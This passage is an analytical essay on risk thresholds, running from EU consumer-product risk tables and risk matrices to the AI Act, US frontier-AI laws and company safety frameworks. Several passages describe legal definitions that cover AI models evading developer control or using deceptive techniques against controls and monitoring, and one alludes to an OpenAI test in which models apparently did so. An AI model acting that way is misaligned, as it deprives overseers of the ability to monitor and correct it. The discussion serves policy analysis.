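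The European Commission's 2019 guidelines illustrate the calculation with a hammer made of poor material. A user knocks a nail into a wall, the head of the hammer breaks, and a piece flies into the user's eye and blinds it. The guidelines put the probability that the head breaks during the hammer's lifetime at 1/10. A flying piece hits the user with a probability of 1/10, hits the head rather than another part of the upper body with a probability of 1/3, and then hits an eye with a probability of 1/20:

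1/10 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/20 = 1/6,000

The guidelines class permanent blindness in one eye as a level 3 injury. The hammer therefore poses a high risk, but not a serious one, at a probability between 1/10,000 and 1/1,000. Small changes in the assumptions lead to a different risk level.

| Assumption | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the guidelines | 1/6,000 | 3 | High |
| The head breaks in 7 hammers out of 10 | 1/857 | 3 | Serious |
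| Half of all users wear glasses that stop the piece | 1/12,000 | 3 | Medium |
| The user was already blind in the other eye | 1/6,000 | 4 | Serious |

The guidelines therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis, in which the assessor raises and lowers an estimate to see whether the level of risk changes. Their example is a decorative candle containing seeds that can catch fire and fill a home with toxic fumes. The estimated probability of a fatal poisoning is 0.00675, which makes the risk serious. If the chance that someone inhales the fumes falls from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the estimate drops to 0.000135, but the risk is still serious. The hammer, by contrast, changes level if its probability moves by one band in either direction. The guidelines suggest taking the higher level when the result changes easily. The delegated regulation does not mention sensitivity analysis, but it does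 not prevent an authority from carrying one out.

The method is still clearly better than the word "serious" alone. Two inspectors who disagree about the hammer can compare their scenarios line by line and may find that they differ only on how close to the wall a user stands. In *Johnson*, judges had no agreed way to estimate a crime's risk and no agreed threshold. Here the table sets the threshold, and inspectors must at least write down the accident they are imagining.

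### What the table leaves open

The definitions of the severity levels still contain several vague words. An injury belongs to level 1 if it does not "substantially hamper functioning or cause excessive pain", and to level 4 if it causes a "severe" loss of function. The 2019 guidelines reduced this problem with a long list of injuries. For example, a bruise on the body is level 2 if it covers more than 50 square centimetres, and a dislocated finger is level 2 but a dislocated shoulder is level 3. The European Commission left this list out of the delegated regulation, so an inspector who classifies the hammer using the regulation alone has to decide whether blindness in one eye is a permanent loss of function (level 3) or a disability of more than 10 per cent (level 4).

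The levels are even vaguer for harm to interests other than health, such as property or the environment. Level 4 is a "large negative effect" and level 3 a "significant negative effect". Irreversibility helps to separate them, but a drafter who used these descriptions to define "serious" would only be replacing it with another vague word, "large".

The number of severity levels also affects the result. In three rows of the table, moving an injury from severity level 1 to level 2 raises the risk by two levels, from low to high or from medium to serious. According to the 2019 guidelines, this happens because the Commission reduced the original method's five severity levels to four. The guidelines describe four as precise enough for consumer products. But a burn that just reaches level 2 can make a product's risk serious partly because the scale has one fewer level.

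An assessor also has to choose how finely to divide the hazards, and this can change the result because only the highest risk among a product's harm scenarios counts. The 2019 guidelines describe a folding chair that can sever a finger, and they treat two gaps in its mechanism as separate scenarios. Each has a probability of 1/6,000, which makes the risk high. Their combined probability is about 1/3,000, and the risk is still high, so the division makes no difference. With seven such gaps, the combined probability would be about 1/857 and the risk would be serious, but each gap assessed separately would still give a high risk. The European Commission refused to add risks together because an assessor could invent hundreds of scenarios and make any product look dangerous. This is a reasonable worry, but the answer may be to describe scenarios more broadly, since the injury is the same whichever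 gap causes it.

Dividing a scenario into more steps can also lower the result. An assessor might add that the user was distracted, then that she didn't pull her hand back in time, and each addition multiplies the probability by another fraction. Combining two steps doesn't change the result if the assessor estimates their joint probability correctly, but assessors can easily overlook that one step makes the next more likely. The delegated regulation limits a scenario to five steps and tells authorities to choose the shortest path to harm. Two of the three worked product examples in the 2019 guidelines, the folding chair and a socket protector, include scenarios with seven steps.

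The table's probabilities are for one product over its whole lifetime, whereas the HSE's tolerability limits are for one person over a year. Suppose a phone charger has a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of electrocuting somebody during its lifetime. The table classes this risk as low whether the manufacturer sells 1,000 chargers or 100 million, although about 50 people would die in the second case. Under the guidelines, an authority considers the number of products sold later, when it decides what to do, and a less-than-serious risk may require quick action if enough people use the product. But the General Product Safety Regulation defines any risk that requires rapid intervention as serious. The charger's risk could therefore be serious under the Regulation even though the table, which is meant to apply the Regulation, classes it as low.

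The assessor also decides who the user is. Children get hurt more easily and often can't read warnings, so a scenario with a child may have a higher probability. But if few children ever touch the product, the assessor could add that as another step in the scenario and get a much lower probability. The 2019 guidelines advise trying several types of consumer and reporting the highest risk.

An authority can skip the table in some cases because the delegated regulation presumes that certain risks are serious. Some of these presumptions are clear-cut, such as those for small parts in toys for children under three and for drawstrings near the neck of young children's clothes. Another covers products linked to "probable" harms of level 3 or 4 if consumers "cannot be reasonably expected" to take precautions. A buyer can't see that a hammer's steel is weak, so an authority might presume a serious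 risk where the calculation gives only a high one, but it would first have to decide whether a harm with a probability of 1/6,000 is "probable". A company's voluntary recall also creates a presumption of serious risk. This partly brings back the original circularity, since an urgent response to the product becomes the reason for calling its risk serious.

### Cars and military systems

ISO 26262 adds a third factor, controllability, which is how well people could still avoid the harm. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains that engineers rank a hazard in a car by severity, exposure (how often or how long the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) and controllability. They add the three ranks and translate the sum into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The levels run from A to D, and D requires the most demanding development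 process.

Suppose a driver-assistance system could steer a car into oncoming traffic. The possible injuries are fatal, which gives a severity of 3, and cars constantly meet oncoming traffic, which gives an exposure of 4. If drivers could hardly correct the error, controllability is 3, and the total of 10 gives level D. If most drivers could steer back in time, controllability is 2, and the total of 9 gives level C. Krisper estimates that moving from D to C halves the effort of developing the product, so a manufacturer has a strong reason to argue about what "most drivers" can do.

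Exposure is also ambiguous, because engineers can measure it by frequency or by duration. A commuter may drive through a short tunnel on every trip but spend only 1 per cent of her driving time there, so her exposure would be high by frequency but low by duration. Krisper found that the standard's examples leave a gap even if everybody uses frequency. One rank covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those an average driver meets once a month or more, so a situation that occurs eight times a year could belong to either.

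Adding ranks can look like a mathematical error, since ranks only put things in order. Nobody can subtract second place from fifth place and learn how far apart two runners were. It makes more sense on a logarithmic scale, on which every step stands for multiplication by the same factor, because

log(*a* × *b* × *c*) = log *a* + log *b* + log *c*

If each step up in rank always means a factor of ten, adding ranks has the same effect as multiplying the underlying quantities. The steps may be roughly tenfold for exposure, which engineers can measure in hours. For severity, engineers would have to say that a death is ten times as bad as some grave injury, and the standard's verbal classes don't establish this.

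The US Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E (2012), a standard for the safety of military systems, classifies accidents by financial loss as well as by injury and environmental damage. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. It is marginal if it leads to at least one lost working day or a loss of at least $100,000. These limits are easy to apply, but they express value judgements. The crash of a $12 million drone in an empty desert is in the same category as an accident that kills a soldier. An accident that puts two people in hospital is only marginal if both fully recover and the damage is small.

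MIL-STD-882E combines severity and probability into four levels of risk, with "high" at the top and "serious" below it. Safety Gate reverses the order of these two levels, so an engineer who moves from military drones to consumer drones could misclassify a risk by relying on its name. A serious risk in Safety Gate leads to a Europe-wide alert, while the level in the military standard determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk.

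### Cox's objections to risk matrices

The risk analyst Tony Cox criticised the whole method in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). One of his examples, which Krisper retells, uses an older edition of the military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both spills arguably belong to the highest class of frequency. The small one has negligible severity and gets a medium rating, while the large one is marginal or critical and gets a high rating. But the small spills add up to 840 ounces a week:

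5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces = 52.5 pounds

The machine with the lower rating therefore loses more than five times as much fuel. This happens because the highest frequency class has no upper limit, so it covers both a weekly event and one that occurs 840 times a week. The example assumes that the damage is proportional to the total fuel lost. If the soil can absorb an ounce at a time but not ten pounds, the matrix may rank the two machines correctly.

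Cox also argued that a matrix can do worse than chance. Suppose a company classes a probability as high if it is above 50 per cent and a loss as high if it is above £500,000. It rates a hazard as medium if only one of the two is high and as low if neither is. Hazard A has a 70 per cent chance of causing a loss of £50,000, so its expected loss is £35,000. Hazard B has a 40 per cent chance of causing a loss of £350,000, so its expected loss is £140,000. The matrix rates A as medium and B as low, although B's expected loss is four times as large.

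This is not an isolated accident. In both cases the probability and the loss in millions of pounds add up to 0.75. Let *x* be the loss, so that the expected loss is

*x* × (0.75 − *x*)

Every hazard on this line with a low rating has a loss between 0.25 and 0.5 and an expected loss of at least £125,000. Every hazard with a medium rating has an expected loss below £125,000. The ratings therefore rank every low hazard below medium hazards with smaller expected losses, and the company would rank such pairs more accurately by tossing a coin. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that this kind of negative correlation, in which the worst outcomes are the least likely, is quite common. Good safety work helps to produce it, because engineers try hardest to prevent the worst accidents.

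Defenders reply that a matrix is useful even when its ratings are crude. Julian Talbot (2018) argues that it keeps a workshop focused and leads to discussions that are sometimes more valuable than the rating itself. He also notes that Cox only wanted people to use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them, and that Cox's own table of consequences was a poor example. Better definitions would fix some of the problems, but the company's matrix ranks its hazards in the wrong order even though their probabilities and losses are exact.

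Krisper would replace risk matrices with fully quantitative methods. An assessor estimates a plausible range for each factor, and a computer simulates many outcomes to show how likely losses of different sizes are. This works well for fuel or money, but for injuries somebody still has to put a number on a lost eye, and people may disagree about that number as much as they did about "severe".

The objections also matter less to a Safety Gate inspector, who mainly needs to know whether one product is above the line, than to a company that must rank hundreds of hazards correctly to decide which to fix first. The inspector has calculated a probability of 1/6,000 for the hammer before the table converts it to "high". If she reports both the probability and the rating, her colleagues in other countries can see how close the hammer is to the boundary.

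### Article 6(3) of the AI Act

The AI Act mostly avoids such calculations when it classifies systems. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, including recruitment, education and law enforcement. A system intended for a listed use is high-risk unless, under Article 6(3), it poses no "significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act ties this phrase to conditions on what the system does. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a system can be exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task or a preparatory one, supports an activity a human has already completed, or detects patterns in decisions or deviations from them. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, can never be exempt.

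Suppose an employer uses one program to find duplicate job applications, another to correct the grammar in a recruiter's finished notes, and a third to predict which applicants will resign within a year. The first performs a narrow procedural task and the second improves completed work, so both may be exempt. The third is clearly profiling. The suppliers can tell this from the programs' design, without estimating how often a program fails or how much an unfair rejection harms someone. This is an advantage when the harm is to fundamental rights, because nobody has accident statistics for such harms.

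However, this approach matches the risk less closely. A program that wrongly deletes 500 job applications as duplicates may do more damage than one whose prediction the recruiter ignores. Some vague words also remain. A program might copy each applicant's years of experience into a table, sort the table, highlight the top 20 names or hide all the others. The first task looks preparatory and the last one decides who gets an interview, but it is unclear at which step preparation ends.

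The European Commission interprets these and other parts of Article 6 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), but the draft appeared only on 19 May. The Commission interprets the exemptions narrowly. According to Jones Day, a provider that claims one must record the system's intended purpose, the condition it relies on, why that condition is met, and why the system doesn't profile anyone. Several AI systems that jointly influence a decision count as one "complex" system, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by dividing a recruitment tool into five programs with one narrow task each. Safety Gate has no similar safeguard against dividing the risk assessment of a chair into seven scenarios.

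Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act takes from the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company could therefore escape the high-risk category by choosing its words carefully. The European Commission tries to prevent this for general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the chatbot's intended purpose includes them. Forbidding recruitment use in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertisements show recruiters using the chatbot.

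The draft also contains many examples, which the European Commission describes as not exhaustive. Several concern "safety components". A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift. Systems that detect abnormal behaviour in a machine or trigger a safe stop are safety components. So is a lane assistant in a vehicle, even if its maker intended it for convenience, because its failure could endanger people. For critical infrastructure such as the water supply, however, Jones Day reads the draft as covering only systems designed to protect the infrastructure. A program that only saves electricity at a pumping station would not be a safety component, even if a fault in it could cause a flood. On this reading, the term is broader for regulated products than for critical infrastructure.

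The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended its consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final text by the end of the year. It does not appear to have adopted one yet. The Act also allows the Commission to add conditions to Article 6(3) or modify the existing ones. If a new kind of system meets one of the conditions but turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can rewrite that condition without waiting for a new Act.

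## Thresholds for catastrophic risk from frontier AI

The AI Act's list of sensitive uses is of little help in judging the danger of a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use. Lawmakers and companies therefore set thresholds for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, based on the computing power used in training, the deaths and financial losses that a disaster could cause, or what a model can do in tests. Each kind of threshold makes some decisions easier, but the law or policy that sets it still contains vague words elsewhere.

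### Computing power

Developers measure training compute in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

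Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition is hard to apply because models differ in many skills and the most advanced ones change every few months. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model in the example slightly exceeds this threshold, so its provider has to notify the European Commission.

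The provider can then argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. For example, training may have gone badly, so that the model performs worse than others that cost half as much. The Commission has to decide whether the model is far enough behind, which it can't determine from the number of operations. It can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of users. The threshold makes it clear who has to notify and who has to argue, but disputes about the result still depend on the vague term "high-impact".

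Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and provide no such rebuttal. New York originally planned a second condition, a training cost above $100 million, but its final law follows California's coverage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The Californian text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". A company that spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on a first run and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold. But the definition doesn't mention the operations an older model uses to write training texts for a new one, so two honest engineers could reach different totals. Raman, Madkour and colleagues also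 note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that no standardised method exists for measuring compute.

The threshold applies only to a "foundation model", which must be trained on a broad data set, produce general output and be usable for a wide range of tasks. A very large protein model might qualify if designing drugs, enzymes and crop treatments counts as a wide range of tasks.

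### Deaths, injuries and dollars

The three state laws use compute to determine which developers they cover, and each defines the "catastrophic risk" those developers must guard against. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions virtually identical. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, and the Springfield Business Journal reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

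The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures as California's law. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage of more than $1 billion. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

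- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- it evades the control of its developer or user

Under this definition, the deaths or damage must involve one of the three kinds of conduct. The summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these as four separate alternatives, so a reader who relied on it would call any escape from a developer's control a catastrophic risk, even if it could not hurt anyone. The summary also gives the threshold as "50 or more" people, while the law requires more than 50.

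Numerical thresholds make many disasters easy to classify afterwards. An attack that kills 45 people and destroys property worth $900 million falls below both thresholds. But the wording around the numbers can still be unclear. If malware written by a model shuts down ventilators in 12 hospitals over three weeks and kills five patients in each, 60 people have died, but it is debatable whether they died in a single incident. "Property" includes intangible property, so stolen designs can count, but New York's law excludes a fall in the value of shares.

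The definition has to be applied as a forecast, before a disaster happens, but it sets a threshold only for severity and not for probability. Two companies might each foresee an accident with 60 deaths, with one putting the chance at 1 in 500 a year and the other at 1 in 500,000. Both accidents exceed the threshold of 50 deaths, so whether they count depends on whether the risks are "material", a term that has no numerical definition in the law. Safety Gate's table for consumer products would put the two probabilities in separate rows. "Foreseeable" is also unclear, because a specialist in viruses foresees more than a software engineer does.

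It can be hard to tell whether a model "materially contributed" to a harm. For example, a model might explain three of the 20 steps in making a poison, when the poisoner could have found them in a library two weeks later. The laws exclude information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This helps if the library has the same instructions, but less if it has only ten articles that the model combined into one clear procedure. The wording also affects how much the law covers. An earlier version of the RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which the Future of Privacy Forum considered narrower than California's wording.

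California's definition of a "critical safety incident" uses its definition of catastrophic risk. Besides deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, the term covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". California excludes evaluations only for this last kind of incident, and only if they are "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test before the Hugging Face hack measured hacking, so a lawyer could argue that it was not designed to elicit deception of OpenAI. The lawyer would still have to show that the models used deceptive techniques against the company and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

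Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, HB 3506, sets the threshold at 100 people. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of twelve developers and found that some companies also define the harm they want to prevent.

| Text | People | Money | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three state laws | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
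| HB 3506 (Illinois) | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | "Foreseeable and non-trivial" |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion | Not stated |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |

State law requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which starts at 51 victims. A model that might help someone kill 200 people could pose such a risk but fall below a threshold that OpenAI designed to prevent thousands of deaths.

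### Capabilities and the meaning of "uplift"

Company frameworks tie safeguards to levels of capability, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. These thresholds apply before anyone is hurt, and they indicate danger more directly than compute thresholds do because they concern what a model can do.

Many of them depend on "uplift", the additional help a model gives to somebody who wants to cause harm. Stelling and colleagues object that most companies use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much is meaningful. The phrase is also incomplete, because uplift is always relative to a base case. Let *p* be a group's chance of success with the new model and *q* its chance in the base case. There are two natural measures:

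absolute uplift = *p* − *q*

relative uplift = *p* ÷ *q*

Suppose a small group has a 2 per cent chance of making a certain toxin with textbooks and a search engine, a 5 per cent chance with last year's best public model, and a 6 per cent chance with a new one. The new model triples the group's chances compared with textbooks and a search engine, but adds one percentage point compared with last year's model. Two evaluators who accept all three figures could therefore disagree about whether the uplift is meaningful. Raman and colleagues recommend identifying "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk by comparison with appropriate base cases. This removes the ambiguity, but somebody still has to decide how large an increase must be to count as substantial.

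Several companies have chosen base cases that change over time. Google DeepMind compares its models with "widely available" ones, according to Stelling and colleagues, and Meta's threshold requires that a model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had similar capabilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. A changing base case can produce a sorites argument in practice. If every new model makes an attack 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the best existing model does, no single release adds much, but after 20 releases an attack is about 6.7 times (1.1²⁰) as likely to succeed as it was at the start.

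A fixed base case, such as the tools available in 2023, would prevent this, but it becomes less realistic every year. A company would have to hold back a model over knowledge that anyone could get from its competitors, and would lose business without making the public much safer. Reporting both comparisons would at least show how much of the risk is new and how much has accumulated.

Some frameworks have also become less specific. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework referred to "dual-use scientific protocols" in its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had two cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks. The third version refers to "uplift in reference scenarios" and has a single cyber threshold. It also drops the example of a doubled pace of progress from the threshold for AI research. Shorter text can be easier to keep up to date, but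 it gives outsiders less to check.

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Raman and colleagues quote this line from the commitments: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Diver's idea of giving a rule to a sample of readers suggests a simple way to check whether a threshold meets this standard. Several evaluators would receive the same test results and decide separately whether the model has crossed the threshold. If they disagree, more tests may not help, and the company should first rewrite the threshold.

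Raman and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety. If a company wants to act by the time a group's chance of success reaches 10 per cent, and its tests may underestimate that chance by half, it should act when the tests show 5 per cent. A margin also helps with vagueness, because the company can set its trigger where almost everyone agrees that the danger is still moderate, and argue less about where it becomes severe.

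### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI measured how much such frameworks commit companies to do. They derived 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power and applied them to twelve frameworks. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 per cent on one it meets to the highest possible standard. Two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others reviewed them for consistency.

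| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The lowest overall score was 8 per cent, for Cohere. Risk analysis, which includes thresholds, has the lowest value in the bottom row, so a company could not write good thresholds just by copying its competitors. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for quantitative capability thresholds. None scored more than 10 per cent for quantitative thresholds on safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get around a model's restrictions may succeed. Companies often used terms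 like "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition, numerical or verbal. No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability.

The percentages measure what a company commits to in its framework, so a company with good practices and a short document would score badly. A company could also score well by setting an exact threshold that is far too high. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scale has unclear boundaries, for example between "partially addressed" (25 per cent) and "moderately addressed" (50 per cent). They reviewed scores until few disagreements remained, so the final scores don't show how often separate raters would have agreed. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The low scores are still hard to dismiss, because readers can check the quoted passages and see that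 they contain no number.

The study rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which has since changed considerably. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues contrast this change, for which Anthropic published extensive reasons, with changes by xAI and Google DeepMind that came without a clear justification.

### Two classifications in 2026

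In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity. In September it classified the model as Critical. An evaluator may be unable to rule out a level because it lacks evidence that more testing could provide, as the August statement seems to suggest, or because the level's definition is unclear. If a model breaks into six of 40 supposedly well-defended systems, further attempts will give a more precise success rate, but they won't settle whether six systems are "many" or whether a company with one outdated server was "well-defended".

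OpenAI could settle the classification in September because it wrote the framework and decides how to apply it. An outsider can't tell from the label alone whether OpenAI had new results or had decided to read its definition broadly. A company could make this clear by publishing its results along with how it interpreted each vague word. Someone who interprets "many" differently could then reclassify the model without repeating the tests.

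"Cannot rule out" can also serve as a threshold. A company would apply the stronger safeguards unless it can show that a model is clearly below the level, so it would apply them when evidence is missing or the case is borderline. This gives the company a good reason to test more, since an untested model would always get the stronger safeguards. The drawback is that some harmless models will get them too. People can also disagree about when a model is "clearly" below a level, although a mistake there is less dangerous than one at the level itself.

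In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced actors who want to cause harm. Yet the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The two statements are compatible if the word "novel" limits the threshold to new agents. A model could save a well-equipped laboratory months of work on a known agent and still be of little use in inventing a new one.

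Some of the uncertainty is factual, because nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to build a new biological weapon with a model's help. Evaluators instead use proxies, such as questions about laboratory problems or harmless tasks that need similar skills, and a good result on these leaves some doubt about the real task. Better proxies could reduce that doubt, but they would not settle what "novel" means. A known toxin with one small chemical change might be novel to a chemist but familiar to a doctor, because the existing treatment still works. If Anthropic's threshold is meant to prevent attacks that existing defences can't stop, the doctor's sense of "novel" is the better one.

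A threshold also has to specify whether it applies to a model with or without safeguards. Testing without safeguards shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy, while testing with them shows what an ordinary customer could do. Unless the threshold specifies which it means, two evaluators may test different systems and think they disagree.

### Arbitrary lines, gaming and drift

Critics often call all these thresholds arbitrary, and in a sense they are. There is no moral difference between an attack with 50 victims and one with 51, and nothing happens inside a model at its 10²⁶th operation. A supervaluationist would reply that a drafter may choose any number that does not reclassify the clear cases. Agreeing on one number also lets a developer that works in California, New York and Illinois use one definition, which would be harder if each state had looked for its own ideal figure. The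 complaint has more force when a small difference has large consequences. Requiring a published safety report for a model just above the line is easier to defend than requiring its developer to stop work.

Gaming a threshold means deliberately keeping a measurement below it without reducing the danger. A company could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, or train a small model on the answers of a large one. It could also put little effort into testing a model and report that it found no dangerous capability. The state laws prevent some of this. They count later training together with the first run, and they combine a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates, so a company can't avoid the $500 million threshold for "large" developers by splitting into smaller companies. They do much less to prevent inadequate testing, which an outsider can hardly detect from a published summary.

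The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. The developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Auditors get access to unredacted documents, so they may notice that a company skipped tests it had promised. But they assess whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements for frameworks and reports, so they can find that it fully complies with a framework whose thresholds are too high.

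A company can also rewrite a threshold that has become inconvenient. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and the final framework of August 2025 no longer included them. The timing doesn't prove a motive, and the draft was never binding. SB 53 now requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer can still weaken a threshold, but critics can compare the two versions.

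Even if nobody cheats, a proxy can drift away from what it stands for. Training methods improve, so later developers need less compute for the same capability. If the requirement halves every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today takes a sixteenth of that after four years:

10²⁶ ÷ 2⁴ = 6.25 × 10²⁴ operations

A model with the same dangerous skills would then fall below both the American and European thresholds. The California Legislature foresaw this and wrote in its findings that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future.

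Regular revision is the usual remedy. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute thresholds meet the first two criteria well, but outsiders usually have to rely on a developer's own records to verify how much compute it used.

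However, California's revisions are meant to keep "frontier model" applying to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If ordinary models pass 10²⁶ operations in 2029, the department could sensibly recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁷. Models as dangerous as those of 2026 would then fall outside the law because better ones exist. The AI Act has a similar difficulty, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A legislature concerned about danger would have to lower the threshold as methods improve, which would bring many more companies under the law every year.

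Capability thresholds also drift because the same skill can do more or less damage depending on who has it and how well others can defend themselves. Raman and colleagues therefore call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous once most companies have used similar models to repair their systems, but more dangerous if criminals learn to get much better results from it with cheap additional tools. Ten of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated scored 10 per cent or less for monitoring such outside changes.

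Training compute can still be a reasonable first filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when no capability test is possible, and a regulator can use it to decide which models need a closer look. The filter's mistakes matter less if the regulator can extend the rules to a dangerous small model and exempt a harmless large one, as the AI Act allows.

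## Autonomy: degrees, levels and measurements

The "long-range autonomy" in OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned how long a model can work alone. People also call a system autonomous because nobody supervises it, because it is allowed to take many kinds of action, or because it chooses its own goals. These are four different scales, so one system can be more autonomous than another on one scale and less autonomous on a different one.

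Suppose a flower grower has a controller that keeps her greenhouse at 20 degrees by opening a window or switching on a heater. It has run for six years without her ever checking it. Suppose also that a chemistry laboratory has an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The agent stops every 30 minutes so that a chemist can read everything it has done, but it is allowed to search the web, write programs and order materials, and it decides which reactions to study.

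| Scale | Greenhouse controller | Laboratory agent | More autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of supervision | Nobody watches it | A chemist reads every step | Controller |
| Length of unaided work | Six years | 30 minutes | Controller |
| Breadth of permitted actions | A window and a heater | Web searches, programs, orders | Agent |
| Choice of goals | None, because the grower chose the temperature | Chooses which reactions to study | Agent |

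Deciding which of the two is more autonomous overall requires deciding how much each scale counts. A fire inspector would care most about supervision, because a faulty heater can burn all night before anyone notices. A regulator worried about chemical weapons would care more about permitted actions and goals. The weights stop mattering only if one system scores at least as high as the other on every scale, as the agent would if it ran unwatched for ten years.

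Whether a safety claim is true can also depend on the choice of scale. If the heater starts a fire at night, that disproves the claim that "the system does not act autonomously in ways that create a serious risk of harm" when "autonomously" means "without supervision", but not when it means "in pursuit of goals the system chose itself".

### "Varying levels of autonomy" in the AI Act

The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (29 July 2025) interpret this phrase as requiring "some reasonable degree of independence of actions" from humans, and exclude systems designed to work only with full manual involvement.

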